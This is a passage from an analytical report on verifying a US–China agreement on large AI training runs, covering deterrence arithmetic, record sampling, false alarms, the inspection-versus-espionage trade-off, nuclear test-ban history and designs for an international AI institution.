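The expected payoff from cheating falls below zero once *d* exceeds *G* / (*G* + *L*). If *G* is 10 and *L* is 2, inspectors need more than an 83 per cent chance of catching the cheat. If *L* rises to 10, they need a little over 50 per cent, and if it rises to 40, a little over 20 per cent. The same rule applies to the earlier example, in which monitoring failed when the chance of discovery was below one in three, because the cheat stood to gain 1 over joint restraint and to lose 2.

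Heavy losses would therefore make up for weak instruments, but only if other governments impose them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the think tank that published Dodge and Hochberg's critique, claims that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The institute is hostile to arms control, and the United States did publicly accuse Russia of testing a banned missile, but Russia kept the missile. If governments act on only half of the breaches they find, even perfect instruments leave a cheat with a 50 per cent chance of escaping punishment, which is far too high to deter cheating when *G* is 10 and *L* is 2.

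Deterrence also works better against a state that wants to stay hidden. Cryptographers used to design protocols either for participants who follow the rules but snoop, or for participants who will do anything. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010) added the "covert adversary", who is willing to cheat but wants to avoid being caught. A protocol for this case only has to catch cheating with a chosen probability. In one of the paper's designs, one party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation, and the other opens all but one to check them and uses the last. A cheat who corrupts one copy has to guess which one will stay closed. With a similar precaution for the inputs, the chance of catching a cheat is 50 per cent with three copies and about 90 per cent with ten. The factor corresponding to the number of copies was at least 680 in a rival protocol that could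 withstand participants who will do anything.

Cankaya applies this idea to states in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Suppose a method of defeating a network tap works one time in five. A state that doesn't mind being detected can try it ten times and has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If a better method goes unnoticed four times in five, a state that must stay hidden has only an 11 per cent chance of using it ten times without being detected. This comparison makes inspection look somewhat more effective than it is, because a state can build a replica of the monitoring equipment and practise in secret until it has a method that hardly ever fails. A state can also openly refuse inspections, as Russia did under New START, in which case better detection adds nothing.

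The formula also assumes that a state loses its gain when inspectors catch it. Aumann and Lindell separately treat the case where the state keeps its gain, which they compare to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. This case applies to a government that has finished its secret run and copied the model. It can expect *G* − *d* × *L*, so cheating is worthwhile unless *d* × *L* is greater than *G*. With *G* at 10 and *L* at 2, even certain detection would not deter it, because *L* would have to exceed 10. An agreement with modest penalties therefore has to catch a run before it ends.

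### How many records to check

Suppose a share *f* of a data centre's records comes from forbidden work, and inspectors examine *n* records at random. The formula used earlier for informants applies here too:

chance of finding at least one bad record = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 0.1 per cent of the records are in breach, 3,000 independent samples have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The size of the archive hardly matters, so the same 3,000 samples would be enough for a million records or a billion. The table gives the number of samples needed for that probability and for the 83 per cent in the deterrence example.

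| Share of records in breach | Samples for 83 per cent | Samples for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| **1 per cent** | 180 | 300 |
| **0.1 per cent** | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| **0.01 per cent** | 18,000 | 30,000 |

A large secret run on declared chips would take up much more than 0.1 per cent of the work. In the earlier example, a laboratory hid a quarter of its computing by understating its utilisation. If that quarter appeared in the records, eleven samples would have a 96 per cent chance of including some of it.

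A state hiding a violation would try to keep it out of the records that inspectors sample. Inspectors can sample only what the taps captured, so a hidden cable or an undeclared building defeats the method whatever the sample size. The state can also keep the sampled records clean if it can predict which ones inspectors will pick or rewrite them after the choice. Fingerprints taken during the run prevent rewriting. To make the selection harder to predict, each party could contribute a random number to it, so that neither controls the result.

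Inspectors also have to recognise a bad record when they see one. In the earlier example, one test caught only 16 per cent of the altered training segments. At that rate, inspectors would need about 19,000 samples instead of 3,000. Finally, the samples have to be independent. Suppose inspectors pick 30 hours at random out of 1,000 and read 100 records from each. They have still read 3,000 records, but if all the forbidden work took place in one hour, their chance of finding it is 3 per cent. An inspectorate that reported only the number of records it had read would hide this difference.

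### Telling breaches from errors

Errors cause more trouble as the number of checks grows. Suppose inspectors make 10,000 checks, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of raising an alarm over honest work. They can expect about ten false alarms. If there is also one real breach, and they catch it with 95 per cent probability, the chance that any single alarm is real is:

0.95 / (0.95 + 10) ≈ 9 per cent

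A government that accused its rival after one alarm would usually be wrong. As Cankaya warns, the agreement will soon collapse if the verifying party treats every technical fault as a violation, but accepting every fault as an accident gives a cheat a ready excuse.

A second check can remove nearly all false alarms if the two checks make errors for different reasons. If separate equipment with the same error rates re-examines every alarm, only about 0.01 false alarms should remain on average, while a real breach still has a 90 per cent chance of being flagged by both checks. An alarm that both checks flag is then about 99 per cent likely to be real. But if a software bug that affects both checks causes half of the ten false alarms, those five remain, and the chance that any one remaining alarm is real is only 15 per cent.

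Follow-up could therefore go in stages: repeating the computation on other machines, checking neighbouring records, consulting the laboratory's logs and staff, and finally using managed access. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a sequence like this that ends in a definite finding of error or malice, and to run the system for a while beforehand to learn its usual faults. An honest state would go through the early stages about ten times in every 10,000 checks, so those stages should be designed to reveal very little.

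A larger membership makes it harder to know whom to blame. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2018) model a defender that can't be sure which of several attackers struck and is worse off if it retaliates against an innocent one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, they all do, because the defender suspects the first more and the others less. They had cyberattacks in mind, but it would also be hard to tell who ordered a secret run on rented chips in a third country.

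Following up an alarm takes time. Suppose a secret run lasts 100 days and inspectors have a 2 per cent chance each day of raising an alarm that exposes it. Their chance of exposing it over the whole run is 87 per cent, which is enough for deterrence when *G* is 10 and *L* is 2. If they need 30 days to confirm an alarm, only alarms raised in the first 70 days can be confirmed before the run ends, and the chance falls to 76 per cent, which is too low. Confirming alarms faster could therefore improve deterrence as much as a better sensor would.

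According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, the American negotiator Paul Nitze said in the 1980s that verification was effective if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit. James Baker, then secretary of state, later added that it should reveal patterns of small violations too. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* notes that this standard does not require certainty. The standard is hard to apply to AI because nobody can yet say how large a secret training run would have to be to count as militarily significant.

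### Why inspection can make a state less safe

States that want an agreement sometimes refuse more access, even though it would improve most of these figures. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) proposes a bargaining model to explain why. State A monitors, and state B may arm. In each round, A either offers B a settlement of their disputes or takes a costly step, such as an attack, sanctions or a build-up of its own. B decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer and whether to arm in secret. Arming costs *k* and succeeds in any one round with probability *λ*. If it fails, A notices the attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher when B has admitted monitors.

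Without a deal, B arms, A may respond, and both bear the cost. A deal would save them a total of *S*. A can offer B up to that amount as a reward for restraint and take it away if B's cheating comes to light. Leaving out the discount that the full model applies to later rounds, restraint is worthwhile for B if:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *T* − *k*

Here *T* is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished by A. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is what B can expect from cheating. If *λ* is 0.1, *k* is 1, *T* is 120 and *S* is 20, *τ* must be at least 0.5. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

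Monitors also see things unrelated to the treaty, which may include a weakly defended base or a depot short of shells. If this knowledge helps A enough in a war or an arms race, A will do better by exploiting it than by honouring the deal. B expects this and refuses such access. The resulting ceiling on *τ*, the level of monitoring, is the security requirement. If the ceiling is 0.7, any level between 0.5 and 0.7 satisfies both states. If it is 0.4, no level does, and the two states end up arming or fighting even though restraint would have left both better off.

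In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon and however slow A's response. B could allow more inspection until cheating was no longer worthwhile, and *τ* would never need to reach 1. On this account, fear of cheating can't explain why arms control is rare, because inspection could remove that fear. Deals fail because of the value of everything else that inspectors see.

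Coe and Vaynman's most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the invasion of 2003. Washington was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. The organisation that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and the palaces inspectors wanted to search were his homes. Almost all the obstructed visits involved such places, and captured recordings show him and his officials discussing the danger to the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

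Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Limits on those would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how little war material it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for medium-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

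These cases cover arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The documents show officials weighing the trade-off in their own words, which is better evidence than a correlation. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and officials can use fear of espionage as an excuse. In the 1980s the Soviet leadership concluded that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

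The Iraqi case should also worry designers of AI rules. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear safeguards. That presumption is sensible when inspectors ask only for evidence that an honest state could safely give, but refusal is a much weaker sign of a violation when they ask for more.

### A data centre with civilian and military customers

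Suppose a declared site has 100,000 H100s. A laboratory trains its models on 80,000 of them, and the armed forces and an intelligence agency use the other 20,000. The government would probably want to keep inspectors away from those 20,000 chips. But in 100 days they could perform about 7 × 10^25 operations, seven times the European threshold, so a blanket exemption would defeat the agreement.

Inspectors who gain access may learn much more than whether the chips were training a model. Daley lists how quickly the state can mobilise computing, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work, and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process. A rival could use knowledge of mobilisation speed in an AI race and knowledge of the national security sites in a war. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, mixing customers at a site lowers the most access a state can accept. It may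 also raise the least access that verification needs, because inspectors have more kinds of legitimate work to tell apart from training.

The state could move its military work to a separate building. Inspectors would then check the laboratory's 80,000 chips closely and apply a cruder test to the other 20,000, such as confirming that their connections are too slow for a large training run. They would learn how many chips the armed forces have but not what those chips compute. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the United States and other powers made a similar compromise. It provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but left out military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman argue that critics of this gap overlooked the possibility that Iran would have found a more transparent deal too dangerous to accept.

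Their model also predicts that open societies find inspection easier, since much about them is already public. On that basis the United States would have less to lose from inspection than China, because American data centres belong to companies and journalists often write about them. But American laboratories are ahead, so they may have more technical secrets worth stealing, and it is hard to say which government would accept less inspection.

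The model fits the example agreement less well in that it treats arming as pure cost, whereas a training run can earn its owner a great deal of money. The agreement would let the runs continue, so the parties would mainly save the expense and danger of emergency programmes launched in a panic. That saving could be fairly small. In the numerical example, if *S* fell from 20 to 12, the minimum for *τ* would rise from 0.5 to about 0.91, which is above any ceiling a government with military customers would be likely to accept.

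### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley thinks these problems feed one another. A state that fears what rivals might infer from its data restricts access to it, which leaves the rivals less sure that the state is complying. Their domestic opponents use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access and makes the fear worse. AI speeds up this cycle because the same software that can detect a forbidden run in chip records can also work out a laboratory's schedule. The inspected state also has to worry about what future systems might find in records it hands over today.

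Daley is correct that a better monitor can narrow the room for agreement. Suppose that, on a scale of access from 0 to 10, inspectors need at least level 5 and the inspected state will tolerate up to level 7. Better analysis then lets inspectors manage with level 4, but the state, now more afraid of what they could infer, will tolerate only level 3, so the two can no longer agree. If the state's limit had fallen only to 5, they would still have had room to agree.

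Past improvements in monitoring have mostly helped. Satellites made the first limits on long-range missiles possible, and the factory sensor helped with the 1987 treaty. Daley gives no example of better analysis breaking up a negotiation, so the loop he describes is plausible but has little historical support. Also, if a rival can already infer a laboratory's schedule from satellite images, power use and job advertisements, an inspector who confirms it reveals little that is new. Daley's argument is strongest for data that only cooperation can supply, such as chip logs, and an agreement on training runs would rely most on these data.

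Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is that the answer to the compliance question should be technically and institutionally separable from the secret, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The sealed facilities and fingerprints described in the previous section are attempts at this. He would have a technical body state in advance what each mechanism can reveal, then test how much leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data.

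Even an answer limited to the fact being checked reveals more when it is repeated often enough. Suppose a site reports only "training" or "not training" once a day. After a year, a rival knows when each run began and ended. Monthly reports would obscure these dates but could delay a warning by a month, so a system that has to warn early can't keep the timing of a laboratory's work entirely private.

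Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure as evidence that leakage can be reduced. The work demonstrated a method for measuring and reducing leakage in six bounded verification tasks, though Daley gives no figure for how much remained. He says that the work doesn't show that a whole regime could be made filterable against a hostile state, and that no safeguard can limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. His assessment seems right. The work suggests that engineers can measure leakage, which is useful to negotiators, but six limited tasks are very different from inspecting a data centre when both its owner and its inspector have first-rate intelligence services.

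### Three inspections or seven

Governments have argued before about how much monitoring is enough, including when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained events. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the United States asked for 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer to allow any inspections and spoke of "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had reduced its request to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three.

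The American figures had some basis in science. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), the negotiator Arthur Dean described a formula of one inspection for every five unidentified events. This gave 12 inspections a year based on Soviet scientists' count of at most 60 such events on their territory, and up to 20 based on the higher American count. Better instruments later let Dean suggest eight to ten. When he asked his Soviet counterpart, Vasily Kuznetsov, for scientific evidence that distant stations were enough, Kuznetsov replied that this would only prolong the discussions. Dean also thought that two or three inspections a year meant one in practice, because Washington would always want to keep another in reserve.

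The Soviet figure of three inspections was a limit on exposure, whereas Dean's was an estimate of what detection required. Khrushchev often said that three were sufficient and that any more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the wider disagreement in similar terms. Washington saw promises to disarm without adequate control as empty, and Moscow saw inspection before disarmament as espionage.

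A rough calculation shows why seismology alone could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose that six of the 60 unidentified events in a year are secret tests and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections give a 28 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven give a 54 per cent chance. (Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious events and do better.) If a cheating state would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from an undetected test, detection has to be more than 50 per cent likely to deter it, so seven inspections are enough but three are not. If it would lose four times as much as it would gain, the threshold falls to 20 per cent and three are enough. Seismologists could not say which ratio was right, because that depended on how much Moscow valued a secret test and how the world would react to its discovery.

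Officials in the Kennedy administration disagreed about the number of inspections. Kennedy told Khrushchev in December 1962 that inspections were essential, and "not just because of the concern of our Congress". On 15 July 1963, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three visits. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

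Gallagher wrote her doctoral dissertation on this history, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), and later published a book on verification politics. Daley concludes from her work that monitoring capability alone does not determine what counts as adequate verification. His example is muffling a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easy and treated any remaining possibility of it as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity and how much a state would lose if caught.

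Allan Krass, in *Politics of verification* (1985), thought that both supporters and opponents of arms control exaggerated. Supporters boasted that satellites could read Soviet licence plates, and opponents produced long lists of violations. Since nearly all the evidence was secret, the public could not judge between them.

Coe and Vaynman accept that domestic politics was difficult but blame the trade-off. Without it, they argue, a government could just agree to whatever monitoring its most sceptical critics wanted. This assumes that the critics have a fixed standard, and it fails if they oppose any agreement and raise the standard each time someone meets it, which is the behaviour Daley warns about. In the test-ban record, Khrushchev's talk of spying fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation well, while the quarrels in Washington over numbers fit Gallagher's.

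A comparison across treaties also suggests that risk alone doesn't determine how strict verification is. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, scored the intensity of verification in a range of treaties. Those on high-risk subjects averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions, which politics explained better than risk did. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8, while the Open Skies treaty, which lets members fly over one another's territory to take photographs, scored 36.5, more than the high-risk average.

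A standard for verifying training runs might be "detect any undeclared run above 10^26 operations with 80 per cent probability within 30 days". Engineers can say what meeting that standard would cost and what it would expose, but not whether a government could accept 60 per cent or 60 days instead. Daley wants the parties to agree on the threats to test against before anyone proposes a method of evasion. Independent teams would then repeat the tests and publish the range of uncertainty, and a panel cleared by both sides would handle the sensitive parts.

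Writing the number down early would also make it harder to change. Inspectors can plan around the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium, for example, and a government that wants a stricter standard has to argue openly for a different number.

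## How the institution could be built

To apply a standard such as "80 per cent probability within 30 days", someone has to receive the declarations, send inspectors, judge whether unexplained records amount to a breach, and decide how to respond. Proposals for an AI institution differ mainly over who should judge and who should respond.

### Five designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an early survey of the options. It describes a commission to assess the science, an organisation to set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to give poorer countries access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. Of these, only the standards organisation could run the example agreement, and the paper predicts that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult". The table compares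 the designs that have since attracted the most attention. Some of the funding entries are inferences, because few proposals give details about funding.

| Design | Members | Powers | Inspectors | Funding | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency like the IAEA** | Nearly all states | Inspects sites and reports breaches to the UN Security Council | International staff | Dues from all members | Foreign staff enter leading laboratories |
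| **Certifier of national regulators** | States that meet a common standard | Certifies states; members restrict trade with the rest | Mostly national regulators | Mostly national budgets | Governments inspect their own companies |
| **US–China secretariat** | Two, with others joining later | Compares records and requests access | Staff from both governments | The two founders | Nobody can break a tie |
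| **Joint laboratory** | States that share the work | Trains the largest models itself | Partners working inside | Shares of the cost | The leader gives up its lead |
| **Coalition treaty** | The US and China, then nearly all states | Limits training, controls chips, permits force | A technical body, plus American and Chinese teams | Members of the governing council | A founder can block findings against itself |

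An agency modeled on the IAEA would have the broadest support for its findings. The IAEA's board has 35 member states and can find a state in breach by majority vote. But its inspectors come from many countries, and an inspector who reads a laboratory's training code can take home far more useful information than one who weighs a container of nuclear material.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify states instead of laboratories. The idea comes partly from civil aviation, where an international body sets standards and audits how well each country supervises its own airlines. National regulators would deal with the laboratories, so fewer foreigners would see their secrets. According to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a state could fail certification because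 its rules were too lax or it did not enforce them. Certified states would then refuse to import its goods if their supply chains used AI, and could stop selling it chips.

Governments usually prefer to let others bear the cost of sanctions. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest that a state should have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. A government that spared an offender would then risk losing its own certificate, so states would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

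Certification seems better suited to ordinary commercial safety than to rivalry between great powers. The plan covers only civilian AI, so it leaves out the secret military and intelligence runs that a rival government fears most. An import ban would also be hard to apply to China or the United States because, once most companies use AI, a ban on goods that depend on it would cover most of a country's exports.

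National regulators pose a further difficulty. *Local detours on a narrow path* examines a similar plan, in which independent national regulators could shut down training runs and dissolve companies, and objects that regulatory independence is not even an aspiration in China's political system. National laws also do not yet share a common measure. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that 17 of the 20 define which general-purpose models their rules cover, but only the European Union and South Korea combine the definition with a numerical trigger. A certifier could not assess how well regulators enforce a compute threshold in the jurisdictions that lack one.

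A secretariat run by Washington and Beijing, as in Daley's version of the example agreement, would need far fewer signatures, but it would still need officials in both governments who could answer its questions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government yet has a structure that combines the technical skill to test models, authority over national security and access to top leaders. An official who can explain an unusual chip log, for example, may not have the power to let inspectors into the building.

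A joint laboratory would remove the need to monitor the largest permitted runs from outside, because the partners would carry them out together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI. States would still have to search for hidden runs and persuade the leading companies to give up their most valuable business. Ho and colleagues warned that even a joint project limited to safety research might struggle to get access to companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories that need them.

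Coalition treaties combine limits on training with control of chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) is an early draft, based partly on the nuclear and chemical treaties. The much longer draft by Scher and colleagues puts an Executive Council in charge, whose only members at first are the United States and China. Every positive decision needs consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The council appoints that body's director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall him or her at any time. Only council members fund the regular budget.

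*AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, sets out Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified deal that bans runaway improvement of AI by AI, followed by a decade spent cautiously making AI safe and spreading its power widely. The economy would still roughly double every year during this slowdown, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work.

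Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the plan concentrates on the technical problem, which is easier than the political one. Even if governments fear the same danger, they still have to agree on who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds and who inspects sites linked to the armed forces. Plan A would attract China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, and Friedman expects Washington to reject both concessions. Beijing, in turn, would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critical review, a defender of the plan accepts that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. Friedman's objection is weaker against the example agreement, which requires neither side to share algorithms or slow down, but the two governments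 would still have to agree on the threshold and the treatment of military sites.

### What rational design theory predicts

In 2001 the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal argued that states deliberately shape institutions to fit the problems they face. They compared institutions on five variables: membership, scope of issues, centralisation of tasks, control over decisions, and flexibility of terms. Their 16 conjectures link these variables to the temptation to cheat, disputes over who gains, the number of states, and uncertainty about behaviour, preferences and the state of the world. Most of the conjectures apply to training runs.

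| Variable | Conjecture | Prediction for the example agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Temptation to cheat and doubt about preferences favour a restricted club | Admit only states that open their own runs to monitoring |
| **Membership** | Disputes over gains favour a wider club | Add states that can offer chips, energy or money in a bargain |
| **Scope** | Temptation, disputes over gains and larger numbers all favour wider scope | Link declarations to chip supply, rare earths or safety research |
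| **Centralisation** | Uncertainty, temptation and larger numbers favour a central body | Send all records to one secretariat |
| **Control** | Unequal contributions favour unequal votes | Give the US and China more say than others |
| **Control** | Larger numbers leave each member with less control | Drop individual vetoes as states join |
| **Control** | Uncertainty about the world makes members want more control | Let each founder block a new threshold |
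| **Flexibility** | Uncertainty about the world and disputes over gains favour flexible terms | Revise the threshold often and allow withdrawal |
| **Flexibility** | Larger numbers favour fixed terms | Agree on the method of revision before others join |

Several of these predictions conflict. Nobody knows how fast training methods will improve, so each founder will want a veto over the threshold, but an agreement with forty members could hardly ever revise the threshold if any member could block the change. Each prediction assumes other things are equal, and the theory provides no way to weigh predictions that conflict.

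Phasing out the founders' vetoes could resolve part of the conflict. The founders might keep their vetoes for the first few years, with a clause that replaces them with a large-majority vote once a certain number of states has joined. They would have to agree on that clause at the start, because a government that already holds a veto seldom gives it up. The UN Security Council, for example, has had the same five veto powers since 1945.

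Centralisation is also more complicated in practice than the conjecture suggests. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, one technical body collects the information, but the United States and China analyse it separately, since neither is likely to rely on a verdict from international staff alone. Information is fairly easy to centralise because both sides gain from having more of it. Judgments about breaches are harder to centralise because they directly affect each side's security.

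### Why two states are not enough

The United States and China could make the first bargain because most frontier developers work there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, another country might catch up in a couple of years. The example agreement does not pause anything, but by the same estimate a third country might be able to carry out runs that the founders would want to know about within a couple of years. Other places also control much of what a large run needs.

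| Place | What it controls | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands** | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines | Can refuse new machines and servicing for old ones |
| **Germany** | Mirrors and lasers for those machines | Can hold up ASML's production |
| **Japan** | Other chip-making tools, coatings and materials | Can slow factories in several countries |
| **Taiwan** | TSMC, the main maker of advanced AI chips | Can cut new supply and report where chips went |
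| **South Korea** | Most of the fast memory that AI chips need | Can prevent makers from finishing chips |
| **Malaysia and Singapore** | Data centres and routes for the chip trade | Can reveal or close a route around the rules |
| **United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia** | Energy, money and land for very large sites | Can host undeclared runs or require declarations |

According to the UN brief, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have already used their leverage over the chip supply chain together, through export controls that keep certain chips and chip-making machines from China.

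These forms of leverage work at different speeds. A cloud company can close an account in a day, a memory maker can reduce chip deliveries within months, and a refusal to sell lithography machines may take years to have much effect. Host countries could therefore do the most to stop a training run on rented chips. The UN brief describes a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training, and the cloud company would check that notice before renting out a large number of chips. Extending this duty to the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia would depend on local law and a few large companies.

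Taiwan is the most awkward case, since Beijing regards it as part of China and would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear inspection. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also involves the United States. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC's factories without settling Taiwan's status.

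Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, for instance through export controls, reduces the number of governments that must take part. Concentration would also make inspection easier, but it would leave more countries resentful, and a country without chips has little to lose by helping a smuggler.

### From alarm to response

Suppose that taps at a declared Chinese data centre record work that matches no declared run, and that the work comes from a secret 100-day run on 20,000 H100s. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for most of the steps that would follow.

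1. **Alarm.** The United States notifies China, the director-general and the Executive Council. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the message.
2. **Clarification.** China must explain the records within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten.
3. **Challenge inspection.** If the explanation fails, the United States may ask the council for an inspection. Once the council agrees, China has 24 hours to open the site, and officials may meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. Both governments must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.
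4. **Finding and vote.** The inspectors report only what bears on the agreement, and the council decides whether China broke it.
5. **Response.** The council may require more monitoring, make China give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

If the council debates for a week and the inspectors need ten days, a finding takes 23 days. An alarm on day 10 of the run would leave more than two months to act after the finding, but an alarm on day 80 would lead to a finding three days after the run ended.

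The more serious problem is that the council works by consensus and China is one of its two members, so China would have to vote for an inspection of its own site and then for a finding against itself. The procedure could work well against Malaysia or Brazil but would fail against either council member, and theirs are the training runs that matter most.

Negotiators could copy the rule for challenge inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. In a council of two, it would go ahead unless both members objected, so either could force an inspection of the other. The annual limit would give some protection against harassment. The same rule would be harder to apply to findings of a violation, because neither government would let the other convict it alone. But a panel of scientists whom both had approved in advance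 could publish the technical facts, which other governments could act on even if the council reached no verdict.

In the nuclear system, the IAEA's board can declare a state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, but only the council can order all UN members to impose sanctions. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto such an order. The board reported North Korea in February 2003, but China opposed council action. The council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb. When the board reported Syria in 2011, Russia and China opposed any action, and the council took none.

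Even a successful referral can take years. An Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in August 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February. The council imposed sanctions in December 2006. In that time, a laboratory could have completed fifteen consecutive 104-day training runs. Referring a breach by the United States or China would achieve nothing, since both hold a veto.

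In 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put nuclear energy under an international authority. He insisted that no state should be able to veto punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because other states usually voted with the Americans and partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia could not protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI agreement could similarly suspend chip deliveries 30 days after an unexplained alarm unless both founders agreed to continue them. Suspending deliveries would then not require a vote, though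 suppliers would still have to comply.

### Penalties, withdrawal and sabotage

Suspending chip supplies would hurt a cheating state slowly. If a country had 2 million AI chips and was receiving another 100,000 a month, a three-month suspension would leave it with 2 million chips instead of 2.3 million, or 13 per cent fewer. It could continue its secret run on the chips it already owned. The penalty would also fall unequally. The United States could cut China off from American chips, but China would need Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands to do the same to the United States, and all three depend on American protection. The best response China could make on its own would be to withhold rare earths.

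Wider inspection fits the offence better. The secretariat could check ten times as many records, or require the state to open all its large data centres for a year. This would let an innocent state clear its name and make it harder for a guilty one to repeat the offence. But the state might not be able to allow that much access safely, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give, and might then leave the agreement.

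States have insisted on a right to leave most arms treaties. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, remove or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. Malaysia might accept this under pressure, but the United States and China seem very unlikely to. For the example agreement, a long notice period is useful only if monitoring continues throughout, because a state could finish three 104-day training runs in a year. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect, and claimed in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

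Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to withdrawal that they left out of their draft. Both countries could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or chips could need regular approval from several states to keep working. The parties could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party left. All three would discourage withdrawal, but they would also make a country's economy depend on its rival's restraint. A shutdown in a crisis over Taiwan could do as much damage as an attack.

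*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage to deter states from seeking dominance through AI. They argue that a state close to such dominance should expect its rivals to disable its AI project, first by covert means or cyberattack and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. This deterrence would not require a council vote or trust between states. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

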